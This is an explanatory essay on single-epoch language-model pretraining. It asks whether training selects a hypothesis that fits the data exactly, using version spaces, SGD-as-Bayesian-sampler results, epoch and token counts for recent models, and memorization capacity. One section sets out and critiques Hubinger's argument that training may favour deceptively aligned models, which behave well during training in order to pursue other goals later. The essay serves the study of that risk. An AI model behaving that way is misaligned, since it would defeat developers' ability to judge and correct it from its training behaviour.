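# Single-epoch pretraining and the idea that training selects a hypothesis that fits the data

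## What does it mean to say that training picks a hypothesis that fits the data?

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, in which a neural network learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In single-epoch (one-pass) pretraining, each piece of text contributes to only one update of the network, so each update uses new text.

Much theoretical writing about neural networks assumes a different kind of training, a search that ends at some function that fits all the training data. It explains the finished model by asking which of the many fitting functions the search tends to find. Some arguments about deceptive models rely on this description. A deceptive model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it would pursue later. Whether they apply to language models depends partly on whether a network trained only once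 on each piece of text ever fits that text in the sense the arguments require.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), called the context, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which large models have billions. Each setting of the weights computes one function from contexts to next-token probabilities. Here, a *hypothesis* is any such function that some setting of the weights can compute. Different settings can compute the same hypothesis.

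The usual score is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Log loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6 nats. Training loss is the average over text used for updates, and held-out loss is the average over text never used for updates.

Suppose a corpus contains only the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", and a model's only task is to choose between "mat" and "sofa" as the last word. The model has a single weight *w*, and the probability it gives "mat" is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At *w* = 0, each word has a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a distance equal to the size of the slope times a number called the learning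 rate. With a learning rate of 1, the first update raises *w* to 0.5 and the probability of "mat" to 0.62, and lowers the loss to 0.47.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data, so in this tiny corpus every update is an epoch. The loss is 0.35 after the second epoch and about 0.01 after the hundredth. It never reaches zero, because a probability of 1 would take an infinite weight, so interpolation means reaching essentially zero loss on every training example. If the developer stops after the first epoch, when the loss is 0.47 and still falling, the model is undertrained. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. SGD estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at a time.

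Suppose the next context is one that was not in the training data, "The dog sat on the". The one-weight model cannot distinguish dogs from cats, so it will favour "mat" again. A larger network could fit the cat sentence equally well and answer "sofa" for the dog. Both answers are consistent with the training data, so which one results depends on inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over another beyond their loss on the data. Gordon and desJardins's survey of how learning systems select a bias quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances".

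### The exact-fit set

Mitchell's definition assumes a learner that first finds the rules consistent with its training examples and then chooses among them. Mitchell (1977) had described such a method three years earlier in *Version Spaces*. It learns from positive and negative examples by storing a description of all the rules that agree with the examples so far and removing those that conflict with each new example. Mitchell discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

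Lecture slides from the University of Auckland define a hypothesis *h* as consistent when *h(x)* equals *c(x)* for every training example *x*, where *c(x)* is the label that the training data attach to *x*. The version space is the set of all available hypotheses that are consistent. Learning theorists call an algorithm that always returns a member of this set a consistent learner. For neural networks, *exact-fit set* is a plainer name for the set of hypotheses that reproduce every training example. A hypothesis that returns probabilities reproduces an example when it gives essentially all the probability to the token that came next.

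Adding a prior turns the exact-fit set into a Bayesian calculation. A prior is a weighting of the hypotheses before any data arrive. The rule is to keep the prior, delete every hypothesis that errs on the data, and rescale what is left so that it sums to one. In symbols, for a hypothesis *f* and training set *S*,

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

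where *P(S)* is the total prior weight of all the hypotheses that fit.

Suppose the task is to label coloured shapes "yes" or "no", and four hypotheses are available. The first example is a red circle labelled "yes", and the second is a blue square labelled "no".

| Hypothesis | Prior | After "red circle: yes" | After "blue square: no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to everything | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Yes if red | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
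| Yes if blue | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes if a circle | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The hypothesis "yes to everything" began with the largest weight, but one error eliminated it. The two remaining hypotheses keep their prior ratio of three to one, because the data can eliminate hypotheses but don't change the relative weights of those that remain. The prediction for a red square ("yes", with probability 0.75) therefore comes entirely from the prior. The order of the examples doesn't affect the final column. If a third example labelled a red circle "no", it would eliminate every hypothesis, *P(S)* would be zero, and the formula would be undefined.

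### Evidence from small classifiers

The picture of training as listing hypotheses and crossing out those that don't fit the data isn't literal, but it would still be a good approximation if gradient descent arrived at each fitting function about as often as the Bayesian rule predicts. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether it does.

Their prior is the probability that a network computes a given function when its weights are random, as they are before training starts. Their posterior, defined above, is the distribution you would get by drawing random weights over and over and throwing away every network that makes a mistake on the training set. They asked whether SGD, which starts from one random draw and follows the slope of the loss, finds the same functions with similar frequencies.

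In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits on 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues repeated the training up to a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run at the first epoch with 100% accuracy on the training images, and discarded any run that didn't reach that accuracy within a set number of iterations. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched. For the Bayesian side, they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to a random network that becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide.

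About 10^30 functions, each a different labelling of the 100 test images, fit the training set perfectly. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Bayesian rule. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function had a probability near 10^−30. Functions found in both samples held 97.7% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. Mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The correlation also held, sometimes less tightly, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias is already present in the untrained network, in how random weights map to functions, and that SGD adds only second-order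 corrections.

Those corrections can be sizable in practice. In one comparison using the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and a fourfold increase in the learning rate brought it back down to 2.14%. Randomizing 20% of the training labels revealed a larger problem for this picture. SGD then averaged 13.4% test error against 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and the functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the SGD probability. The paper's explanation is that the match depends on a strongly lopsided posterior, and noisy labels make it less lopsided. An image classifier trained on partly random labels is only a rough analogy for a language model, but text also contains much that no rule predicts.

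Every network in the comparison had reached zero error on its training set, because the experimenters kept training until it did and dropped the runs that did not. They measured classification error, which counts an answer as right if it falls on the correct side of a threshold. Zero classification error is a weaker condition than interpolation in log loss, since a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 makes no error but still has a log loss of 0.67 nats. The experiments therefore support the exact-fit picture for small two-class problems that a network can get entirely right, but they don't cover training that stops before reaching zero error.

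### How the picture entered the debate on deceptive models

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is among the most explicit uses of this picture in AI safety. Hubinger points out that a deceptive model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically throughout training. A developer therefore can't tell from their behaviour which one training will produce, so Hubinger turns to inductive bias. His example is a classifier that learns from blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies by colour, although shape would have fitted the training data equally well. This is the case in the table above, with a prior that favours colour.

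Researchers don't understand the inductive biases of neural networks well, so Hubinger works through two scenarios. Under *high path dependence*, separate training runs can converge to very different models, depending on the route each takes. Predicting the outcome then requires studying how many changes a network must go through to become a certain kind of model, and how much each change improves its performance. Hubinger cites as evidence that separate fine-tuning runs of BERT, an earlier language model, sometimes generalized quite differently despite using the same data, and that reinforcement learning with an identical set-up sometimes works and sometimes fails.

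Under *low path dependence*, similar training processes converge on essentially the same solution whatever happens early on. Hubinger says that in this case one can think of deep learning as finding "the simplest model that fits the data". The space of models has so many dimensions that training can reach "the whole manifold of minimal loss solutions", and it selects the simplest of them according to some set of biases. His evidence includes the work of Mingard and colleagues, as well as grokking, in which a network seems for a long time to learn nothing general about an arithmetic task but eventually settles on the exact algorithm.

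Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he considered both scenarios plausible, with a continuum between them. He argued that deception was the likely outcome in either case. In the comments on the published transcript, he added that the path-independent case is probably easier to analyse, and that he considered his analysis of it more robust because it does not require tracking a complicated sequence of events.

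In the talk, he describes the experiments as comparing gradient descent with random weights "conditioning on good performance". But Mingard and colleagues conditioned on zero training error, which is a far stricter condition in most settings. The difference matters little for digits, where good networks reach zero error, but it could matter a great deal for text.

Set out in steps, the low-path-dependence inference runs as follows.

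1. Models with different goals, some aligned and some deceptive, can all perform perfectly in training.
2. Training reaches the set of hypotheses that fit the training data, and has access to the whole of that set. *(This step needs the exact-fit set.)*
3. All members of the set have the same loss, so only inductive bias can choose among them.
4. Inductive bias acts much like a fixed prior that favours simple hypotheses, and the route taken in training matters little.
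5. Deceptive models are simpler to specify than aligned ones when the training objective is complicated.
6. Training will therefore tend to produce a deceptive model.

Most of the controversy has been about the fifth step. The second gets less attention, and its role is easy to misjudge. An aligned model and its deceptive double tie even without an exact fit, because models that behave identically have equal loss at every stage of training. The exact fit is needed to rule out models that err on some examples but are simpler, or that gradient descent reaches sooner. If training stops while such models are still possible outcomes, ranking the perfect performers by simplicity does not predict which model training will produce.

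Hubinger's "minimal loss" can mean the lowest attainable loss, which need not be zero, so the set of minimal-loss models may exist even for unpredictable data. The inference still requires training to reach that set. His high-path-dependence argument depends less on the set because it compares the steps taken during training, but it also assumes that every kind of model being compared ends with perfect training performance.

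### Where language-model pretraining departs from the picture

Hubinger was mostly thinking of training on a task hard and varied enough that only a model with full understanding does well. Pretraining on text differs from this in three ways.

First, developers run pretraining mostly in one pass. The digit classifiers of Mingard and colleagues were trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images until they classified every one correctly. In one-pass training, developers update a language model once on each passage, and a single update shifts its predictions only part of the way. In the cat example, it raised the probability of "mat" from 0.50 to 0.62. Later updates on other passages may strengthen or undo that change, and the developers do not go back to check. No step in the procedure rules out a hypothesis for getting an earlier example wrong.

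Second, pretrained models do not interpolate their training data. If we add a second sentence, "The cat sat on the sofa", to the tiny corpus, the same context has two continuations, and no function from contexts to probabilities can give both of them a probability of 1. The best hypothesis gives each a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of 0.69 nats on that word. This is irreducible loss, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor because text is not fully predictable. The exact-fit set for the two sentences is therefore empty, as it was for the red circle with contradictory labels. Long contexts seldom recur word for word in a real corpus, so a large enough network might in principle avoid the problem by memorizing the continuations. Pretrained models do not come close to doing this across their whole corpus, and their average training loss stays well above zero.

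Third, the result depends on when training stops and on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the updates rises, stays level and falls during training. The stopping point hardly mattered for the digit classifiers. With the Adagrad optimizer, Mingard and colleagues found much the same agreement whether they stopped at the first perfect epoch or continued through 64 of them. These choices matter more in a run that ends early. If the cat model had used a learning rate of 0.5 in its single epoch, it would have finished at a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.62, on the same data and from the same starting weight.

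The result of even a long run depends partly on the training schedule. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe how SGD with a constant learning rate first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it, whereas SGD with a decreasing rate converges to it. Developers of language models usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining and stop when they have used up their budget of text or compute, typically while the loss is still falling. A different budget, or a different plan for lowering the rate, would give a different hypothesis from the same corpus and initial weights.

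## How often do large language models see their training data?

Until about 2019, developers usually trained language models on the same text dozens of times. Developers who publish their figures now mostly train on their text about once, although the text they assemble can include some documents several times.

### From a hundred epochs to one

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists the epoch counts of well-known models of the time. The original GPT was trained for 100 epochs, BERT for 40, and Sparse Transformer for between 70 and 120. Repetition makes sense when data are scarce, such as when people have to label every example by hand. Komatsuzaki argued that it was wasteful for text, because a developer could collect more web pages for much less than the cost of training on them.

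In his main experiment, he trained a network with 45 million parameters (weights) either ten times through 45 million tokens or once through 450 million tokens from the same benchmark. Both runs lasted 65,000 updates and used the same amount of computation. The one-pass run matched the ten-epoch run's best held-out loss after about 20,000 updates, making it 3.3 times as fast. With a smaller network of 18 million parameters, the one-pass run was 1.9 times as fast. These models are tiny by current standards and the comparisons all used one corpus, so the exact ratios may not hold for larger runs.

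Komatsuzaki explains that a network trained repeatedly on the same examples can overfit, lowering its loss on them by learning their accidental details without improving its loss on held-out text. He found no overfitting in his one-pass runs. When every batch is new, the average loss on the last few batches is close to the loss on held-out text, so he considered a separate validation set hardly necessary. The loss curve from a one-pass run therefore measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text, not how well the finished model fits text from earlier in the run. Measuring that fit requires evaluating the final weights on the old batches.

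He also advised developers to abandon regularization, meaning techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. One such technique, dropout, switches off a random share of the network's internal features at each training step, and in his one-pass runs it only slowed learning.

Developers of the largest models also stopped using dropout, but nobody tested that decision thoroughly until Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained BERT-base on 10 billion tokens of web text, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the deduplicated Pile corpus. They compared runs without dropout to runs with dropout rates of up to 30%, and to runs that used dropout only for the first 35% of training. The models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text and did better on tests of grammar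 and question answering, but were only slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also hurt performance, and the harm grew with the dropout rate.

Dropout made these models' held-out loss worse. It should have improved the loss if they had been overfitting, so the result suggests that learning too little from each passage was the bigger problem. Liu and colleagues turned dropout back on when fine-tuning for question answering, because that took more than one epoch. They acknowledge that overfitting becomes more likely as the parameter count rises, and their largest model is far smaller than current ones. They still expect the result to hold in similar settings, partly because they found it in two kinds of model across a range of sizes.

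### Token counts in recent models

In 2025, Liu and colleagues described single-epoch pretraining as common to modern language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the more explicit accounts. The institute assembled a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources, and it counts one pass through this mixture as an epoch. The 7-billion-parameter model had a learning-rate schedule designed for 5 trillion tokens, and the developers stretched its second half so that the run would reach the end of the mixture. They stopped the 32-billion-parameter run at 5.5 trillion tokens, so that model did not train on about 7% of the mixture during this stage. Both models then trained on a further 100 billion tokens that combined the best of the pretraining data with mathematics, code and other tasks, and this stage may have repeated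 some text.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, from a corpus of "more than 32T tokens". The close match suggests that each model was trained on the corpus about once. DeepSeek does not say how many of the tokens are unique, so the corpus may itself contain repeated text.

The total rose to 45 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with one in eight coming from material that includes images. There is some evidence that DeepSeek planned to repeat data. When the same sample appeared in both the text-only and the multimodal collection, DeepSeek kept the multimodal version and applied "the larger epoch count" of the two. Samples, or at least the collections they came from, must therefore have had epoch counts, but DeepSeek does not publish the values. It also tried to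 keep the same samples from appearing in both the main stage of pretraining and the later stage that extended the model's context.

Each update in that run used 100.6 million tokens, so the run took roughly 447,000 updates. A passage that occurs once in the corpus contributes to only one of those updates, along with about 100 million other tokens.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token totals or epoch counts for their leading closed models. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that even developers who release their models' weights seldom disclose much more than a total. The claim that the most capable models also train mostly in one pass is therefore an inference from open models. The inference is reasonable because the economic argument for fresh text applies to every developer who can still get it,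 but a closed developer running short of good text might repeat more of it than outsiders suppose.

### Passes over the mixture and passes over its parts

A developer can make a single pass over a mixture and still train on parts of it many times. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web pages and 0.1 trillion tokens of textbooks, and builds a mixture with 9.5 trillion tokens from the web pages and 0.5 trillion from the textbooks. One pass over this mixture trains the model on each textbook five times and leaves out 5% of the web pages.

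Droste and colleagues publish this kind of breakdown for Soofi S, a German-English model, listing each source's raw token count, the number of times the source was repeated, and the resulting "effective" token count. The effective tokens for the main phase total about 23 trillion, of which the run used 20 trillion, or 87% of an epoch. In the second phase, which concentrated on high-quality text, the run used about 6.6 trillion tokens from a pool of 6.3 trillion, slightly more than one epoch. An epoch here is one pass over the pool, including any repeats, so the model sees text repeated in the pool more than once per epoch.

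NVIDIA also saves its best text for late in training. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the mixture favours diversity for the first 15 trillion tokens, about 75% of pretraining, and then favours quality. This implies a total of about 20 trillion tokens. The corpus for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) contains 25 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists Wikipedia among the high-quality sources that dominate its second phase. Wikipedia is small compared with the web, so increasing its share of such a long run probably means repeating it.

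For some training runs, it is hard to say where an epoch would begin or end. Motif Technologies trained the model in *Motif 3* (2026) on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of them from NVIDIA's public collection. The run began with 19 datasets and expanded to 57, and the developers gradually changed the proportions, so the model was learning to predict a different distribution at the end than at the start. The token count also depends on the tokenizer. Motif's tokenizer packs more text into each token than most, and the company estimates that the same corpus would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under the other tokenizers it compared.

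Synthetic rewrites also make repetition harder to count. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) separates fresh tokens from derived tokens, which come from repeating or paraphrasing the fresh ones. Filtered and synthetic web text make up about 49% of the first phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra and 38% of the second. Training on an article and then on a paraphrase of it repeats the facts but few long sequences of tokens. DeepSeek treats low-quality machine translations and the output of weaker models as "implicit duplication" and filters them out of the V4.1 corpus, because they mostly restate existing information and could do harm in a long training run. For the exact-fit set, a paraphrase matters less than a literal repeat, since a model can learn the facts in an article without learning to predict its wording.

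The clearest exception to single-epoch pretraining is Loopie, a pair of models from IQuest Research that apply each of their layers twice. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of four epochs over about 570 billion unique tokens of high-quality web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens in all. (The paper's overview of pretraining inconsistently gives 3 trillion for this stage.) A second stage added 1.26 trillion tokens of code, mathematics, synthetic reasoning and other selected data. Some of that was web text rephrased by another language model, so a few documents may have appeared a fifth time, in reworded form.

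Gao and colleagues chose repetition because their earlier work had suggested that several passes over good text can beat one pass over a larger, worse corpus. This reverses Komatsuzaki's advice for cases where the alternative to repeating is lower-quality text. Still, four epochs are few compared with the original GPT's hundred. Loopie shows that developers can choose to train for more than one epoch, and experiments on how many repeats help or harm are relevant to how many they could use.

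### Two meanings of "undertrained"

Komatsuzaki also proposed a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training length. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a larger model must be trained on less text. In his experiments, the best ratio was about 5 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 model built to test a more careful version of the calculation, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, a ratio of 20. People often call a model undertrained if it was trained on fewer tokens than such a rule gives for its size.

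Few recent models do. LLM-jp, a Japanese research project, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10.5 trillion tokens, as its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes. That comes to

$$\frac{10.5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{8 \times 10^{9}\ \text{parameters}} \approx 1{,}300\ \text{tokens per parameter,}$$

or about 65 times the Chinchilla ratio. Gao and colleagues call the smallest models in their scaling tests "heavily overtrained" at 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Developers accept the extra training cost because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

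LLM-jp's model is easy to assess because it is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. For these models, the ratio depends heavily on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones.

| Model | Source | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter in total |
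|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B (dense) | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 10.5 trillion | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Olmo 3 32B (dense), main stage | *Olmo 3* | 5.5 trillion | 170 | 170 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *DeepSeek-V4* | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |
| Motif 3 | *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | 950 | 40 |
| Soofi S | Droste and colleagues | 26.7 trillion | 8,300 | 840 |
| Loopie-20B, both stages | Gao and colleagues | 3.5 trillion | 1,800 | 180 |

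Every model in the table was trained on far more tokens per active parameter than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost exactly matches the ratio if total parameters are counted instead. Chinchilla was a dense model, so its ratio does not establish which count to use for a mixture of experts, but none of these models had less text than it recommends by either count.

"Undertrained" can also mean that training stopped while the loss was still falling, which is the meaning that matters for the exact-fit set. A model can be undertrained in this sense even if it is overtrained by the Chinchilla standard. Beyond the compute-optimal point, a larger model would have been a better use of the same computation, but the smaller model can keep improving for a long time.

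Soofi S had passed it many times over, at least counting only its active parameters. Droste and colleagues report that its loss declined steadily throughout the 20 trillion tokens of the main phase, then dropped sharply when they switched to better data and began lowering the learning rate. At the end of the planned decay, they found that the slope, apparently that of the loss curve, was still relatively steep, and they added another 1.58 trillion tokens. They also tried a final stage of about 0.3 trillion tokens but discarded the result because it didn't clearly improve benchmark scores.

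A model's benchmark scores can level off while its loss on ordinary text is still falling slightly. Gao and colleagues trained their test models on 1,000 tokens per active parameter so that benchmark results would largely stabilize, but the loss may still have been falling.

A flat loss curve would not mean that a model had fitted its data either. In Komatsuzaki's one-pass runs, the loss of a small network eventually approached a constant well above zero as the network ran out of capacity to absorb more text, and larger networks kept improving for longer. Training a small network to its plateau would end the undertraining, but the network still would not interpolate its data.

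## Can any model fit a pretraining corpus, and does the trained one?

A language model could "fit" its training corpus in at least four senses. It could have zero loss on every token, reach the lowest training loss that any function can reach, match the process that produced the text, or reach the lowest loss its own architecture allows. Different hypotheses meet these standards, and their losses on a pretraining corpus differ greatly.

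### Zero loss on every token

No hypothesis could have zero loss on the cat sentences ending in "mat" and "sofa" because they shared a context. The same problem arises in any ordinary corpus, even if no two sentences are alike. Suppose one document begins with "The" and another with "Once". The context before the first token is empty in both, so a hypothesis must give the same first-token probabilities for both. It can't give both words a probability of 1, so it must have some loss on at least one of the documents.

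Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, define a corpus so that a document of 500 tokens supplies 500 contexts, starting with the empty one. The empty context therefore occurs once per document.

Real training pipelines differ in their details, but the proof still holds. Some developers put a special marker at the start of each document, which serves as the empty context. Others join the documents end to end, cut the result into windows of fixed length, and score only the tokens after the first in each window. A large corpus has far more windows than the vocabulary has tokens, so many windows must share a first token. Zero loss is still impossible unless all windows with the same first token continue identically.

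This proof rules out a literal exact-fit set, but the loss it guarantees may be small, because it comes from shared contexts and long contexts are rarely shared. If the unavoidable loss were tiny, a defender of the exact-fit picture could replace "zero loss" with "the lowest loss possible".

### A lookup table of the corpus

The lowest possible training loss belongs to a lookup table. For every context in the corpus, count how often each token came next and use those frequencies as the probabilities. If *c(α)* is the number of documents that begin with the sequence *α*, the table's probability for the next token *γ* is

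$$\hat{p}(\gamma \mid \alpha) = \frac{c(\alpha, \gamma)}{c(\alpha)}.$$

Madden and colleagues show that any hypothesis with different probabilities on these contexts has a higher training loss. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the loss as the entropy of the table plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how varied the continuations of repeated contexts are, and training cannot remove it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the table's, and is zero only when they agree.

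The table's own loss is easy to work out if all the documents are different and each finishes with an end marker. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\frac{c(\beta_1)}{N} \times \frac{c(\beta_1,\beta_2)}{c(\beta_1)} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{c(\beta_1,\ldots,\beta_{T-1})} = \frac{1}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of documents. Each count cancels against the next, so every document costs ln *N* nats in total. Take a corpus of 33 trillion tokens and assume that documents average 1,000 tokens. That makes 33 billion documents, and the logarithm of 33 billion is about 24.2. Spread over 1,000 tokens, the loss is about 0.024 nats per token. Nearly all of it falls on the first few tokens of each document, before its opening becomes unique.

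The table would be useless as a language model. If a context occurred once and "doctor" came next, the table gives "lawyer" a probability of zero. It does the same for every word that never followed the context, though *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that some of these words are missing only by accident of sampling, while others can't follow the context at all.

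But a hypothesis needs to agree with the table only on contexts from the corpus. It can predict anything on other contexts, so many hypotheses could tie for the lowest training loss, and inductive bias would determine which one training selects. In next-token prediction, these tied hypotheses are the closest counterpart to the set of hypotheses that fit the data exactly.

Thrampoulidis studied which solution gradient descent reaches in that situation, using linear models in which the numerical representation of each context is fixed and training adjusts only the final layer. If the model has enough parameters and the data meet certain conditions, the loss can get arbitrarily close to the entropy of the table. The weights then grow without limit, in the direction that best separates the tokens that followed each context from those that never did. No finite weights reach that entropy, because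 the function that converts a network's outputs to probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. So the mathematics of exact fitting also applies to text if the model is large enough.

### Why the table does not fit in the weights

Madden and colleagues calculated how large a model must be to fit a corpus in the worst case. A model with *k* parameters and a vocabulary of *ω* tokens is guaranteed to match the corpus's frequencies for at most about 2*k*/*ω* contexts. They also proved that a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, needs only one layer to come within a constant factor of this limit, and they trained one to the lowest possible loss in a small numerical experiment. With a trillion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 20 million contexts, while a modern corpus has trillions.

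Text is much easier to fit than the worst case, though. Most long contexts have only one recorded continuation, and many follow the same patterns. The bound also assumes that parameters are exact real numbers, whereas a computer stores each one in a limited number of bits. It is better to compare the information in the corpus with the information the weights can hold.

A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If a network reproduced the lookup table, someone with the weights could recover the corpus from very few extra bits, so the weights would have to contain nearly all the information in the corpus.

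Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this link to measure storage. They trained small GPT-style networks on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They counted how many bits the trained model saved in encoding its training sequences. As they increased the size of the dataset, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Networks trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits and those trained with 32-bit numbers 3.83, so doubling the precision added little.

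At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. If each token of a 33-trillion-token corpus carries 2 bits that no general pattern can predict, the corpus needs 6.6 × 10¹³ bits, 18 times as much. The same calculation for three of the models with published token counts gives:

| Model | Total parameters | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Corpus at 2 bits per token | Corpus divided by capacity |
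|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 5.8 × 10¹² bits | 6.6 × 10¹³ bits | 11 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits | 1.1 × 10¹³ bits | 95 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits | 2.1 × 10¹³ bits | 730 |

The figure of 2 bits per token is an assumption, but a recent measurement makes it plausible. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a loss of 0.334 nats per byte on recent text. That is 0.48 bits per byte, or about 1.9 bits for a four-byte token. A better predictor might need fewer bits, since a model's loss can exceed the entropy of the text. But the figure would have to fall below 0.18 bits per token, less than a tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss, for the model's weights to hold the corpus at 3.6 bits per parameter.

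Other estimates of capacity are mostly lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, put it at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A random-label experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed the method of Morris and colleagues, gave about 0.78 bits. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the architecture and the task. Morris and colleagues note that their figure is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the best way to use the weights. But the storage size of the weights sets a ceiling that doesn't depend on any of these experiments. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored every weight as a 32-bit number and training used every bit perfectly, the model would hold 5.1 × 10¹³ bits, still less than the assumed content of its corpus.

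The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is less certain than the other two because the model is a mixture of experts, and Morris and colleagues measured capacity in dense networks of up to about 20 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture of 32 experts stores almost as many facts per parameter, counting all parameters, as a dense network. According to the summary of their result in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), the mixture's capacity was lower by a factor of 1.3 when it had seen each fact 1,000 times and by 1.5 when it had seen each one 100 times, although only 8.8% of its parameters were active for any token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates about 3%, so applying these factors to it is an extrapolation.

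*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to count total parameters. In a simplified memorization task, dividing the network into experts greatly reduces the number of active parameters needed, but the total must still grow with the number of items. None of this work suggests that a mixture of experts can store more than a dense network of the same total size. The finished DeepSeek-V4 models keep the weights of most of their experts as 4-bit numbers, so each of those weights can hold at most 4 bits, only slightly more than 3.6.

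Training for only one pass lowers the realistic figure further. In the random-token experiments, training ran for a million updates with batches of 2,048, or about 250 passes through a dataset of 8 million sequences. Even then, the model in one comparison had stored 2.0 million bits of its largest dataset, but about 3.6 million bits of the smaller ones. Morris and colleagues expected more epochs to narrow the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 epochs.

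A network can fit a corpus exactly when the corpus is smaller than the network's capacity. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with 64-token passages of web text, and the models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew past the network's capacity, the models memorized less of individual passages and their loss on new text began to improve. The researchers attribute this to the network running out of room to store passages separately, so that it has to save space by using what they have in common. The idea that training selects a hypothesis that fits the data exactly would describe a model trained this way on a small, repeated corpus quite well. But current pretraining corpora exceed capacity by a factor of ten to several hundred, so the network can't compute any hypothesis that fits the whole corpus exactly.

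### The source of the text

A third standard is the true conditional distribution, which gives each possible next token the probability it had when the text was written. A model that matched this distribution would fit the source of the text rather than the particular sample. Its training loss would be much higher than the lookup table's, because it would spread probability over continuations that could have occurred but did not.

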